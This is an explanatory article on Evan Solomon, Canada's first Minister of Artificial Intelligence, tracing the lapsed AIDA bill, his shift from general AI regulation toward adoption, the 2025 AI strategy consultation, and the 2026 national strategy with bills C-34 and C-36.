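# Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, and his approach to AI regulation and safety

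## Solomon's career, his new ministry and the AI law that had lapsed

Evan Solomon (born 1968) is a Canadian politician and former broadcaster. On 13 May 2025 he became Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, in the Liberal government of Prime Minister Mark Carney, two weeks after he was first elected to Parliament for Toronto Centre. He had talked about technology for three decades but had never held public office before his election. Canada had no general AI law when he took office. The government of Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, had proposed one in 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but it lapsed in January 2025 while a House of Commons committee was still working on it. Solomon now faced the question of whether to revive the bill, replace it or do without one.

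### From *Shift* to GZERO

Solomon and Andrew Heintzman, who had met as students at McGill University, launched the magazine *Shift* in 1992 as a small quarterly of fiction and author interviews, with a first run of 800 copies. *Shift Happens*, Johnston's profile from about 1997, reports that the magazine had the tagline "New Media and Culture" by its sixth issue and stopped publishing young fiction writers in 1995.

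Johnston had doubts about how the magazine handled its new subject. It ran an article claiming that the Mondex smart card, an early form of digital cash, would "hijack the banks", although two of Canada's biggest banks were going to run the system there. Doug Bennet, a former editor of the trade magazine *Masthead*, argued that *Shift* looked iconoclastic but more often promoted consumer electronics. Solomon partly agreed, and said that people who had called it lightweight "were right in some ways". In a short notice for the *Utne Reader*, also titled *Shift*, Anderson (1999) was kinder and praised the magazine's eye for small stories that slicker rivals missed. Solomon chose such pieces as editor-in-chief rather than writing them, so they are weak evidence of his own views. He still draws on the experience, and said in a July 2026 interview (Nichols 2026, *Q&A*) that he had started *Shift*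 "at the birth of the internet" and that AI is now at the same point.

Solomon spent most of the next twenty years in television. He hosted technology and current-affairs programmes at the CBC, the public broadcaster, including its daily political show *Power & Politics* from 2009. The CBC dismissed him in 2015 after the *Toronto Star* published a report about his art dealings. According to blogTO's *Former Toronto journalist named Canada's first AI minister* (2025), the report alleged that he had brokered art deals with people he had also spoken to as a journalist, including Carney. He then hosted political programmes on the private network CTV. In October 2022 he moved to New York as publisher of GZERO Media, the news arm of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, and he stayed until he ran for Parliament in 2025.

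AI governance was a regular subject at GZERO. In one special report, Eurasia Group's founder, Ian Bremmer, and Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, discussed their plan for a global framework with Solomon. According to GZERO Media, Bremmer and Suleyman proposed five principles of governance and new international organisations that would monitor and reduce risk without stifling growth.

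His own view is clearer in a column from early 2024. Solomon (2024) began with a poll of Canadians in which 75 per cent agreed that technology companies were gaining excessive power and 70 per cent wanted stronger government regulation of them. He also cited American surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 67 per cent feared that government would not go far enough in regulating AI tools. In another, fewer than two in ten trusted Washington to do the right thing most of the time, so people wanted regulation from an institution they did not trust.

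Solomon saw two obstacles to regulating AI, which he called "speed and smarts". The first was that AI moved like a Formula One car and regulation like a tricycle. The second was that governments could not keep up with the engineering, so they would have to recruit the industry to help write the rules. That invites regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies bend the rules to their own interest. He did not conclude that governments should stay out, and wrote that they might regain public trust if they got regulation right. He left open which systems the rules should cover and who should enforce them, and it is hard to tell from the column whether he would legislate as minister.

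### A minister without a department

Solomon's new post did not come with a new department. On the day he took office, cabinet assigned two existing departments, Industry and Canadian Heritage, to support him (Department of Justice Canada, *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage*, 2025). Seven weeks later, cabinet repealed that order and left him with Industry alone (Canada Gazette, *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister*, 2025). The Department of Justice still listed the Industry-only arrangement in regulations current to 14 June 2026. The Department of Industry, known as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), reports to its own minister, Mélanie Joly.

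One set of statutory powers, which has little to do with AI, moved to Solomon on 13 May 2025. Canada Gazette's *Order Transferring from the Minister of Industry* (2025) put him in charge of the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, a regional agency that funds businesses. None of these orders gave his office a budget for AI, and they gave him no AI statute to administer because Parliament had never passed one.

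Much of what a government can do about AI lay with his colleagues:

- ISED, under Joly, had been the home of AI policy and had produced the last attempt at a privacy and AI law.
- Steven Guilbeault's ministry, the former heritage department, had an important part in copyright policy, and so in the dispute over training AI models on protected works.
- The justice minister, Sean Fraser, had the criminal law, and the public safety minister had the federal police and the civilian intelligence service.
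- The Treasury Board set the rules for automated decisions inside the federal government.

In The Canadian Press' *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025), University of Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau welcomed the appointment but said he would wait to celebrate until he knew "who will be in charge of what". His reason, given in The Hill Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for 'cabinet co-ordination' on digital files*, was that under Trudeau, one department had brought forward an online harms bill and another the AI bill, which together would have made two regulators responsible for the same problem, the algorithms and content moderation of online platforms.

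Matt Hatfield, who runs the digital rights group OpenMedia, told the same paper that some separation between AI and ISED was good, and asked for a thorough public consultation if Solomon took up AI legislation again. The July order reduced the separation between the minister and ISED. Solomon sat in cabinet separately from Joly, but her officials worked for him.

### What AIDA would have required

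Trudeau's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, tabled AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The first two parts were a new consumer privacy act and an act to set up a privacy tribunal. AIDA covered AI systems in interprovincial and international trade, according to the text in AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022). It exempted federal government institutions, and products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

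Nearly everything in the bill depended on the term "high-impact system", which it defined as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". Cabinet would write those regulations after the bill had passed. In a debate reproduced on openparliament.ca, the Green MP Elizabeth May called the definition a tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant.

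Under the proposed law, for example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would first have had to assess whether the software was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or "biased output", and monitor whether those measures worked. It would also have had to keep records of all this and publish a plain-language description of what the software was for, what it produced and how the company had limited the risks. If use of the software caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. Anyone who managed the operation of such a system would have had most of the same duties.

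"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Neither definition covered damage to elections or public institutions, or the wider societal risks that people now associate with the most capable models.

The minister could demand records, order a company to undergo an audit at its own expense and require it to act on the results. If a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or offering it. A company that broke its duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, unless it could prove due diligence. Regulations could add administrative penalties for lesser violations. A separate part of the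 act created criminal offences for reckless and malicious uses of AI that cause serious harm, some of which could carry a prison term (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*).

AIDA would not have created an independent regulator. It allowed but did not require the minister to name a senior official of the minister's own department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, and to delegate to that official any power except making regulations. The minister responsible would have been the Minister of Industry unless cabinet designated someone else. If the bill had passed, a one-page cabinet order could have put Solomon in charge of enforcing it.

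### The objections, and how the bill died

The government tried to calm critics with an explanatory paper, AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. It listed factors for deciding whether an AI system was "high-impact", including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use and whether people could realistically opt out. It also set out a two-year schedule for consulting on and drafting the regulations, so nothing would apply before 2025. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, was unpersuaded. He wrote that MPs and the public suspected the bill was "nothing but a shell", and that a marketing document did not answer them (Sookman, 2023).

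Businesses also complained that the bill was vague. They feared that it would overlap with existing rules and that its definitions would differ from those of Canada's trading partners. Developers did not want to be held responsible for what customers did with a system after buying it. In a joint submission that OpenMedia published, civil society organisations and academics called AIDA "fundamentally broken" and said it put human rights at risk for the sake of narrow industry interests. They wanted Parliament to split it from the privacy bill and send it back for public consultation. The bill left so many details unspecified that it gave grounds both for businesses' fear of a burden of unknown size and for civil society groups' fear that industry had shaped the law.

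Champagne answered in November 2023 with amendments that came close to a second draft. ISED (2023) set out seven classes of high-impact use:

1. decisions about employment
2. decisions about who gets a service, and at what price
3. biometric identification, and reading a person's behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating and ranking content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services
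6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies
7. police work

Cabinet could still change the list by regulation, but companies could now read the bill and reasonably guess whether it applied to them.

The amendments also covered general-purpose systems, including models such as those behind ChatGPT. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, put safeguards in place and test them. An outside assessor would then have checked compliance. The developer would also have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could recognise the system's output as machine-made. These requirements were the part of AIDA closest to what people now call frontier AI safety, and they came seventeen months after the bill.

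Champagne's amendments changed less on enforcement. The commissioner would gain powers to investigate, enter premises and test systems, but would stay inside ISED, and the minister would keep the power to order companies to fix what the commissioner found. ISED itself recorded the objection that this put enforcement and economic development in the same department, which the amendments only partly addressed. They also kept the exemption for the government's own use of AI.

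Champagne urged the committee to hurry, warning that delay would leave AI unregulated in Canada "for many more years". His appeal seems to have had little effect, judging by the dates in Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). MPs approved the bill in principle in April 2023. The industry committee took it up that September and held 34 meetings on it, the last on 26 September 2024, without sending it back to the House. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and killed the government bills still in progress. The timing had nothing to do with AI, but the bill was badly placed to survive an interruption because it combined three acts and got its central definition only halfway through its time in Parliament.

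### Geist's choice

Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa, argued in *Solomon's Choice*, a May 2025 *Globe and Mail* column, that the Trudeau government had combined large spending promises with "ill-considered legislation" and left companies confused and civil society frustrated. He thought more money would not fix that, because Canada's public contribution would always be tiny compared with worldwide AI investment. That left Solomon with regulation, for which Geist saw two possible models.

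The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and puts legal requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Geist wrote that Trudeau's ministers had taken the act as their "north star". That description fits the 2022 bill only loosely, because the bill left to later regulations much of what the European act spells out. It fits the 2023 amendments better, since ISED defended several of them as bringing Canada into line with Europe. The American model under President Donald Trump put growth first and favoured flexible guidelines over restrictive rules. Geist called this light-touch regulation, and he expected it to appeal to companies, investors and many consumers but worry experts on privacy and AI.

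Geist thought that Canada risked losing companies and capital to the United States if it followed Europe, but that following the United States might leave it without an effective way to respond to real harms from AI. He did not believe Solomon could avoid the choice: "Canada is going to have to pick a side."

A country can regulate a few harms from AI strictly and leave the rest alone, and the Liberals had already moved some way towards that in the election campaign. The Canadian Press reported that they said little about regulating AI and a good deal about data centres, commercialisation and a tax credit for small and medium-sized businesses that adopt the technology. They did promise to make it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

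## 2025: less emphasis on regulation, more on economic benefit

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, four weeks after he took office, at an Ottawa conference of the progressive think tank Canada 2020. According to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025), he said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure its economy benefited from AI. Geist had described two models a few weeks earlier, and this was closer to the American one. But Solomon also said that regulation would come, in steps, and would focus on privacy and data protection.

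### Four priorities and a bucking horse

Solomon set four priorities for his ministry: scaling up the Canadian AI industry, getting businesses and government to use AI, making sure Canadians trust it, and keeping Canadian sovereignty over it. Most of his concrete proposals served the first two. The government would buy from promising Canadian companies. He expected a public contract to help them raise money abroad (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*). He named Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses, and Ada, which sells AI customer-service agents. Smaller firms might get tax credits for adopting AI.

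Solomon described regulating "the bucking bronco called AI innovation" as a matter of making sure the horse "doesn't kick people in the face", rather than finding a saddle for it, which would be hard. He then immediately turned to people's data and privacy. His comparison separates rules that steer how companies develop AI from rules against particular harms. AIDA's main duties seem closer to the first kind, because they would have required companies to assess and reduce risks before anyone was harmed.

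Two weeks later he told chief executives at Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme for start-ups, that Canada should neither abandon risk mitigation nor "choke off our innovators". In an interview afterwards for BetaKit's *“Light, tight, right” regulation*, he said the country needed rules that were "light, tight, [and] right". "Right" could describe any rule he favoured, but by "light" and "tight" he seems to have meant few rules with narrow aims. CPA Ontario, the accountants' professional body, took the phrase that way in *Light, Tight, Right* (2025), and expected rules on privacy, copyright and data protection that left companies room to innovate.

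### What he thought regulation would cost

Solomon's economic argument was that AI could add up to eight per cent to Canada's gross domestic product, and that laws that constrained innovation could lead to a "terrible productivity loss". In July he said that a country was either "part of the bulldozer" or part of the road.

Solomon also said international constraints on AI had not worked because there were "lots of leakages", and that the United States and China did not want to accept any. By that reasoning, rules that applied only in Canada would hold back Canadian companies and have little effect on the technology itself. He called it a "waste of time" to consult 5,000 people, work out a Canadian solution and go it alone.

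BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* compared the eight per cent figure with other research. Microsoft Canada and the consultancy Accenture had published a similar figure for the effect of generative AI on labour productivity by 2030, while a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces had found only limited gains from the chatbots of the time. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the study's finding may not hold for current systems. The bigger weakness of the eight per cent estimate is that it does not show how much of the benefit from adopting AI a law like AIDA would have prevented.

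It is also hard to tell how much the American position influenced him. Hemmadi (2025), in *Liberals won't reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*, noted that the Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against governments that imposed new requirements on American technology companies. In the same article, Solomon cited Canada's digital services tax and its Online News Act as a warning about copyright payments. Both laws made large platforms pay and angered American businesses and lawmakers. His public case against a general AI law rested on competitiveness and leakage.

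The European Union already had such a law, so Canada would not have been entirely alone in having one. The same week as the Ottawa speech, Solomon told the VivaTech conference in Paris that Canada and Europe had to work together on AI. He feared that other states would "leapfrog ahead of us", and also feared "unconstrained development without any ethics and values".

Industry mostly liked the speech. Adithya Rao, an investment director at Scale AI, a federally funded industry group, called the shift from regulation to adoption exactly what Canadian AI needed. Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, welcomed it but thought adoption was not enough, since Canada would gain more from owning and selling the technology than from using it. Mike Murchison is the chief executive of Ada, one of the companies Solomon had held up as an example. In a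 memo for the business platform Build Canada, he blamed risk aversion in government and business for Canada's lag, but he still supported a general AI law. He wanted the government to bring back Bill C-27, with measures to widen access to AI alongside the regulation of risk.

Privacy advocates agreed with Solomon about where to start. Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told The Hill Times in the autumn that civil liberties groups wanted every part of the reform then, but that their priority was PIPEDA, the existing privacy law for business. He wanted penalties as large as the profits a company might make from abusing people's data, which would be much stricter than "light" regulation.

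Taylor Owen, who studies media and technology policy at McGill University, supported Solomon's approach in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*. Owen (2026) argued that Canada did not need a general act like AIDA, at least at first, and could address most harms through new versions of two lapsed bills, one on online harms and one on consumer privacy. But he wanted these versions to be strong. An independent commission would demand data, audit algorithms and impose penalties, and AI providers would have to assess and reduce systemic risks before and after release. He also accepted that Canada might need a separate AI law later.

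Owen thought the government's plans for adoption were "fraught with risk" without public confidence. Solomon agreed that low trust was slowing adoption. If so, some regulation might speed it up, and the trade-off is less sharp than he made it sound in June. The polls don't show whether regulation would have that effect. Owen cited a Leger survey in which 85 per cent of Canadians wanted government oversight of AI. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* cited an Abacus Data poll in which 52 per cent did not trust the federal government to oversee AI in a way that protected the public. Solomon had written about the same contradiction in 2024.

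### From "not gone" to separate bills

In the June speech, Solomon said that Bill C-27 was "not gone" but that the government would have to re-examine it. On 23 June he told Hemmadi that the Liberals would not reintroduce AIDA wholesale. They were considering which parts to keep in an updated "regulatory framework" and would consult before introducing any new rules. He also said that Canada could not regulate alone, but could not "have the Wild West" either. The framework would also cover copyright. He supported in principle creators' right to be paid when AI companies used their work, but wanted to wait for the courts to decide what the limits were.

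By the autumn he had dropped the idea of a single framework. In The Canadian Press' *Solomon considering age restrictions for chatbots in privacy bill* (2025), published on 24 October, he said he still rejected wide-ranging AI regulation. But he was open to action on urgent problems, and said his privacy bill might include age limits for chatbots and a right to have deepfakes deleted. On 3 December he told a parliamentary committee that his department was working on the bill, but gave no date.

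On 5 February 2026, Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that there would be "a suite of legislation" (*Evidence*, 2026). He said that the justice minister had already tabled a bill on sexual deepfakes, that he himself would introduce one on privacy, and that the heritage minister would also have a part. The Logic (2026) reported that several such bills were before Parliament by 16 June 2026. That month, the law firm Baker McKenzie told clients to expect legislation on select issues, such as deepfakes, but no comprehensive AI law.

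With separate bills, one can pass while another stalls, but they also leave gaps. Solomon's 2025 list covered privacy, copyright, chatbots for children and deepfakes. It had nothing like the duty to assess and test general-purpose models before release that was in Champagne's amendments. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system would have to rely on human rights and privacy law.

### Contracts, computing power and the public service

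On 19 August 2025 Solomon and Joël Lightbound, the minister for procurement, announced a memorandum of understanding with Cohere about using its technology in government. It was non-binding and Ottawa made no financial commitment, according to *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (Hemmadi, 2025). In December the two ministers announced another memorandum, with the Quebec company Coveo. *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation* (Government of Canada, 2025) lists its aims as responsible adoption, talent and sovereign infrastructure.

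Trudeau's government had earlier promised Cohere a larger sum, up to $240 million, for computing power at a data centre in Canada that the American firm CoreWeave was to build. At the February hearing, the Conservative MP Michael Cooper called this a handout to a US company. Solomon replied that the investment was in Cohere, a Canadian company, and that he was not there to tell chief executives how to run a business. That is a weak answer for a minister with sovereignty among his four priorities, because a foreign operator can limit Canada's control over a data centre even if it is in Canada. In November 2026, The Logic reported that Conservatives were challenging the government to justify a $1.6-billion investment in Cohere.

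Carney's first budget, in November 2025, committed nearly $1 billion over five years to large-scale public AI infrastructure under Canadian control, according to Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). Solomon also pointed to the budget's $1.7 billion for recruiting 1,000 leading researchers, though it was not only for AI. Much of what he announced in his first months came from the $2-billion computing strategy he had inherited, including a $300-million fund that helps companies pay for computing power.

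Meanwhile, the federal public service was using AI in hundreds of ways, and in the autumn of 2025 the government began listing them in a public register. Its tools include GCtranslate and an internal chatbot, CANChat. In his June speech, Solomon had suggested that AI could shorten waiting times at the Canada Revenue Agency. The agency already had a chatbot, Charlie. In February, the Conservative MP Michael Barrett said Charlie had cost $18 million and given tax filers wrong information 66 per cent of the time. Barrett asked twice whether that was acceptable. Solomon did not answer directly, but said the government's goal was the highest accuracy.

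### The task force and the thirty-day sprint

In September 2025 Solomon announced he would replace the national AI strategy by the end of the year, well ahead of schedule. On 26 September he named an AI Strategy Task Force of 26 people and gave them 30 days to consult their networks. In BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force*, he said that government suffered from "committee-itis" and that he did not expect anyone to find the list of members perfect.

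The task force grew to 28 members. Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that a large group of Black academics protested that the task force had no Black member, and the government then hurriedly added a law student. The student was Doyin Adeyemi of the University of Toronto, and the other late addition was Sarah Ryan, a researcher at the Canadian Union of Public Employees. Judging by the job titles in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, about half of the final members came from companies, investment firms or business groups. Four of the 28 worked on safe AI and public trust, including Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer. Nobody came from a civil liberties or human rights organisation.

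The public could answer 26 questions online from 1 to 31 October. Four months earlier, Solomon had dismissed the idea of consulting 5,000 people. The consultation drew more than 11,300 responses, the most in the department's history, with 83 per cent from individuals. About 6,500 responses had arrived by 24 October, so nearly 5,000 came in the last week. People may have needed more time, or they may just have answered close to the deadline.

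More than 160 organisations and individuals refused to take part. Amnesty International's Canadian sections, OpenMedia and the director of the Citizen Lab, a digital rights research group, were among the signatories of the open letter in BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. The signatories asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, whose language they called leading. They also listed harms they thought the government was overlooking, including biased welfare algorithms and teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots. Some later set up a rival "People's Consultation on AI", which took submissions until 15 March 2026.

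Their complaint about the survey is partly fair. One question asked what support would make Canada's champions "own the podium", and the questions on adoption assumed that more adoption was good. But another asked which regulations were needed to make AI products trustworthy, so respondents who wanted strict rules could say so.

### What ISED made of the answers

ISED published its findings in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* on 2 February 2026. The department had run the survey's 64,600 answers through survey software and then through four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sorted them by theme and sentiment. Human reviewers checked the results at several stages. ISED reported a success rate of at least 90 per cent for the sorting, which could still leave some 6,000 answers misclassified. It took some of the report's text directly from the models'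 output.

On safety, ISED reported that the public wanted risk-based certification, independent audits, clear disclosure of AI use and bodies to oversee it. Many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded strict regulation with penalties. Some called for strict liability laws, which make a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. ISED said the task force reports favoured trust labels, auditing platforms and tiered risk assessments within "streamlined regulatory frameworks". It concluded there was "general consensus" that trust depended on transparency, accountability and robust governance.

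Two law professors doubted that consensus for different reasons. Teresa Scassa noted that the public's calls for strict regulation and liability appeared throughout the body of the report, but its conclusion discussed certification, audits and AI literacy programmes. She wrote that without a law and a regulator behind them, those measures amount to self-regulation, and she thought the government had been heading there anyway. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the report with the experts' own papers. Nearly all the experts thought trust was essential, but some wanted regulation quickly while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist used two AI systems for the comparison, so it shares some of the weaknesses of ISED's method. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, based on journalists'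 own reading of nearly 350 pages, similarly found a "fractured but urgent road map".

Attard-Frost criticized the method in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, pointing out that ISED had not published its prompts or explained how its reviewers checked the results, and that three of the four models came from American companies. BetaKit added that the report did not show how many people held each view. Scassa credited ISED with publishing the raw answers and the experts' papers at once, which let outsiders check its work.

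Solomon defended the process at the February hearing. He said that AI had done in eight days what would have taken eight to ten months, that its summaries had not determined anything, and that he and his staff had read the task force reports themselves. Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault asked how the government knew that anonymous submissions came from real people and not from AI. Solomon replied that anyone could read the submissions, but ISED had removed the names, so reading them does not show whether real people wrote them. When Thériault asked how many of the 160 critics he had met, Solomon said he did not know who they were.

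The speed was hardest to justify in hindsight. Solomon had told MPs in December that the strategy would be delayed until 2026, and it was published on 4 June, four months after the deadline the signatories had asked for.

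## 2026: the national strategy, the privacy bill and a new regulator

The government tabled two bills within eleven days of publishing AI for All on 4 June 2026, one on online safety and one on privacy. Together they would create a regulator with power over both areas. Solomon had spent much of his first year warning about the cost of regulation, but by September he was sponsoring one of the bills and publicly promising a strong regulator.

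### The harms ministers had in mind

Ministers justified the new rules mainly by citing deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people) and harm to children. In the strategy, the government calls deepfakes a form of sexual violence that people already use, particularly against women and children. Carney mentioned unsafe chatbots alongside deepfakes when he launched the strategy.

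A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, early in 2026 also became part of the case for the online safety bill. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the victims as looming over the bill. In December, the bill's sponsor, culture minister Marc Miller, cited the shooting, suicide and self-harm to MPs as examples of what online hate can lead to.

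It is hard to tell how much the events of early 2026 changed Solomon's mind. They probably made rules more urgent for him, but he had already accepted the need for some of them and was preparing the privacy bill in 2025.

### Trust as an argument for rules

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it, so rules that make AI safer also help it spread. "Trust is not a brake on innovation", the government wrote. A year earlier, Solomon had mostly presented regulation as a burden to limit.

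Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on AI training and literacy in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The figure was about 8 per cent among small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 26 per cent in Germany and 18 per cent in France. The government concluded that low literacy and low trust were "the binding constraints". These figures suggest a link, but they don't show that distrust causes low adoption. A small company may also lack the money, the staff or an obvious use for the technology.

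The strategy has six pillars, which the government groups under trust, opportunity and sovereignty:

- For trust, it would protect Canadians and their democracy from the harms of AI, and build partnerships with allies.
- For opportunity, it would teach people to use AI, and help businesses and public services adopt it.
- For sovereignty, it would build computing infrastructure under Canadian control, and help Canadian AI companies grow.

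The strategy's main target is for 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034. This is ambitious by today's standards, but AI tools are getting cheaper and better so quickly that adoption might rise that far without it. Reaching the target would therefore be weak evidence that the policy had worked.

The government also hopes for a 3 per cent increase in GDP, worth nearly $200 billion. When he argued against constraining AI, Solomon had said it could add 8 per cent, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

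The jobs figure is also imprecise. The government promises "up to 250,000 new jobs" by 2031 through AI adoption in the strategy's list of outcomes, but projects "over 250,000" in a later passage. Both figures are counts of new jobs, before subtracting any that AI might replace. Solomon acknowledged in his foreword that AI raises hard questions about job security, and the government's answer is training and "pro-worker" technology that assists people instead of replacing them. The government also promises up to 90,000 jobs and placements, mostly for young people, half of which would come through the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs.

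The strategy contains less about rules for AI systems themselves. The government promises a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, work on watermarking AI-generated content, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Scassa had warned in February that certification without a law behind it amounts to self-regulation. The strategy does not propose a general AI law, and the law firm DLA Piper, in *Canada tables Bill C-36*, read it as a sign that the government would deal with AI risks through targeted legislation.

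On launch day, Riehl (2026) noted in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* that the strategy revealed little about the coming privacy rules. The privacy bill followed eleven days later.

### Computing power, talent and foreign suppliers

Much of the new money is for computing power. According to the transcript in Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, the Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for it, would get another $700 million. That is fourteen times the new money for the Safety Institute. Carney also announced:

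- $500 million to expand AI adoption and commercialisation in the regions
- a $500-million fund to buy stakes in promising AI companies
- nearly $350 million for research talent and the national AI institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton
- $200 million for AI projects in health care

The government also plans to build a public supercomputer by 2031 for researchers and businesses. In September, Solomon said the government would choose the project that autumn.

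Carney justified these plans by pointing to Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services and data storage. He warned that others could access Canadians' data or that AI "could be weaponised against us". He did not name the United States, though American companies dominate the cloud market. His rule for government purchases was to build in Canada first, then partner with allies, and buy from abroad only as a last resort. Germany is the first partner in what he called the Sovereign Technology Alliance. Solomon similarly argued in the July interview with Nichols that Canada needs its own digital alternatives.

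This infrastructure cannot be fully sovereign. The strategy concedes that nearly all the chips AI relies on are made outside Canada, and that power for large data centres is currently limited. A public supercomputer would give Canada control over who uses it and whose law governs the data on it, but it would still run on imported chips, and another country could restrict their export.

### Bill C-34: a duty of care for chatbots

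Miller, who had succeeded Guilbeault as culture minister, sponsors the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June. Its main provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation for companies that run large social media platforms and major AI chatbots to protect users from harm. To meet this duty, a company would have to draw up a digital safety plan that makes its service safe for children, and a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would judge the plan.

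The bill does not specify what a chatbot company's plan would have to contain. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, asked MPs to write the main subjects into the bill, including addictive design, recommender systems and "interactive safeguards". Otherwise, companies would have to wait for the Commission to tell them what it expects.

This is one of many gaps. In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Geist (2026) counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist. When an MP asked Miller what standards a platform would have to meet, he replied that the government needed a regulator "that can put together precisely these guidelines". One Liberal MP said that settling every issue in advance would take a 1,500-page bill.

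AIDA had the same weakness. The approach is still defensible, because a commission can revise its guidelines faster than Parliament can amend a law. But it works only if the commission is running before the companies and their users have to comply.

That is the main objection to the bill's best-known measure. Large social media services would have to bar users under 16 until the Commission approved their safety plans. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) covers the October debates, in which Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited the government's own estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. In the meantime, he said, millions of Canadians would have to prove their age to services that might later get an exemption. His colleague Tamara Kronis pointed out that the supposedly temporary restrictions had no expiry date.

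Liberal MPs defending the measure described it differently. Kevin Lamoureux called it a ban, while Brendan Hanley called it an "earned exemption model". The timing problem remains under either description. Laidlaw's proposal would solve it by delaying the age limit until the Commission can assess the plans. According to MediaPolicy.ca, Conservative MPs missed the chance to ask Miller's senior officials whether they had a plan for the timing problem.

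The Conservatives have put more effort into opposing the bill's definition of hate. They want the stricter test from criminal law. Other critics fear that the threat of large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The government answers that the bill creates no crime and doesn't require platforms to remove hate speech, only to deal with it in their plans. Taylor Owen supported that position before the committee, asking Conservative MPs whether he had a constitutional right "to receive amplified information". His point was that a platform can leave a post up without recommending it.

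The duties to reduce systemic risk that Owen proposed in his task force report go further than a plan to protect children. The Commission could perhaps ask chatbot companies to cover some of these duties in their plans. A company that sells AI to banks or employers but has no public chatbot would seem to fall outside the duty of care.

### Bill C-36: what the privacy bill would change

Solomon's own bill, C-36, would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and replace the privacy part of PIPEDA. It is the third attempt in six years to do so, as the law firm Fasken noted in *Bill C-36* (2026). Like PIPEDA, it would rely mainly on people's consent to the use of their data. It would also recognise privacy as a fundamental right and strengthen people's right to have their data deleted.

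The right to deletion is also the part of the bill most clearly useful against deepfakes, which Carney had promised to address as part of the right to privacy. It helps after someone has made a deepfake, but prevention is more a matter for criminal law and for the companies whose tools can produce deepfakes.

Businesses would have to treat children's data as sensitive. Every organisation would need a documented privacy programme, scaled to the amount and sensitivity of the data it holds. The regulator could fine a company up to $25 million or 5 per cent of its global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data*. The bill is not "light" on penalties, since this maximum is well above AIDA's for breach of its duties.

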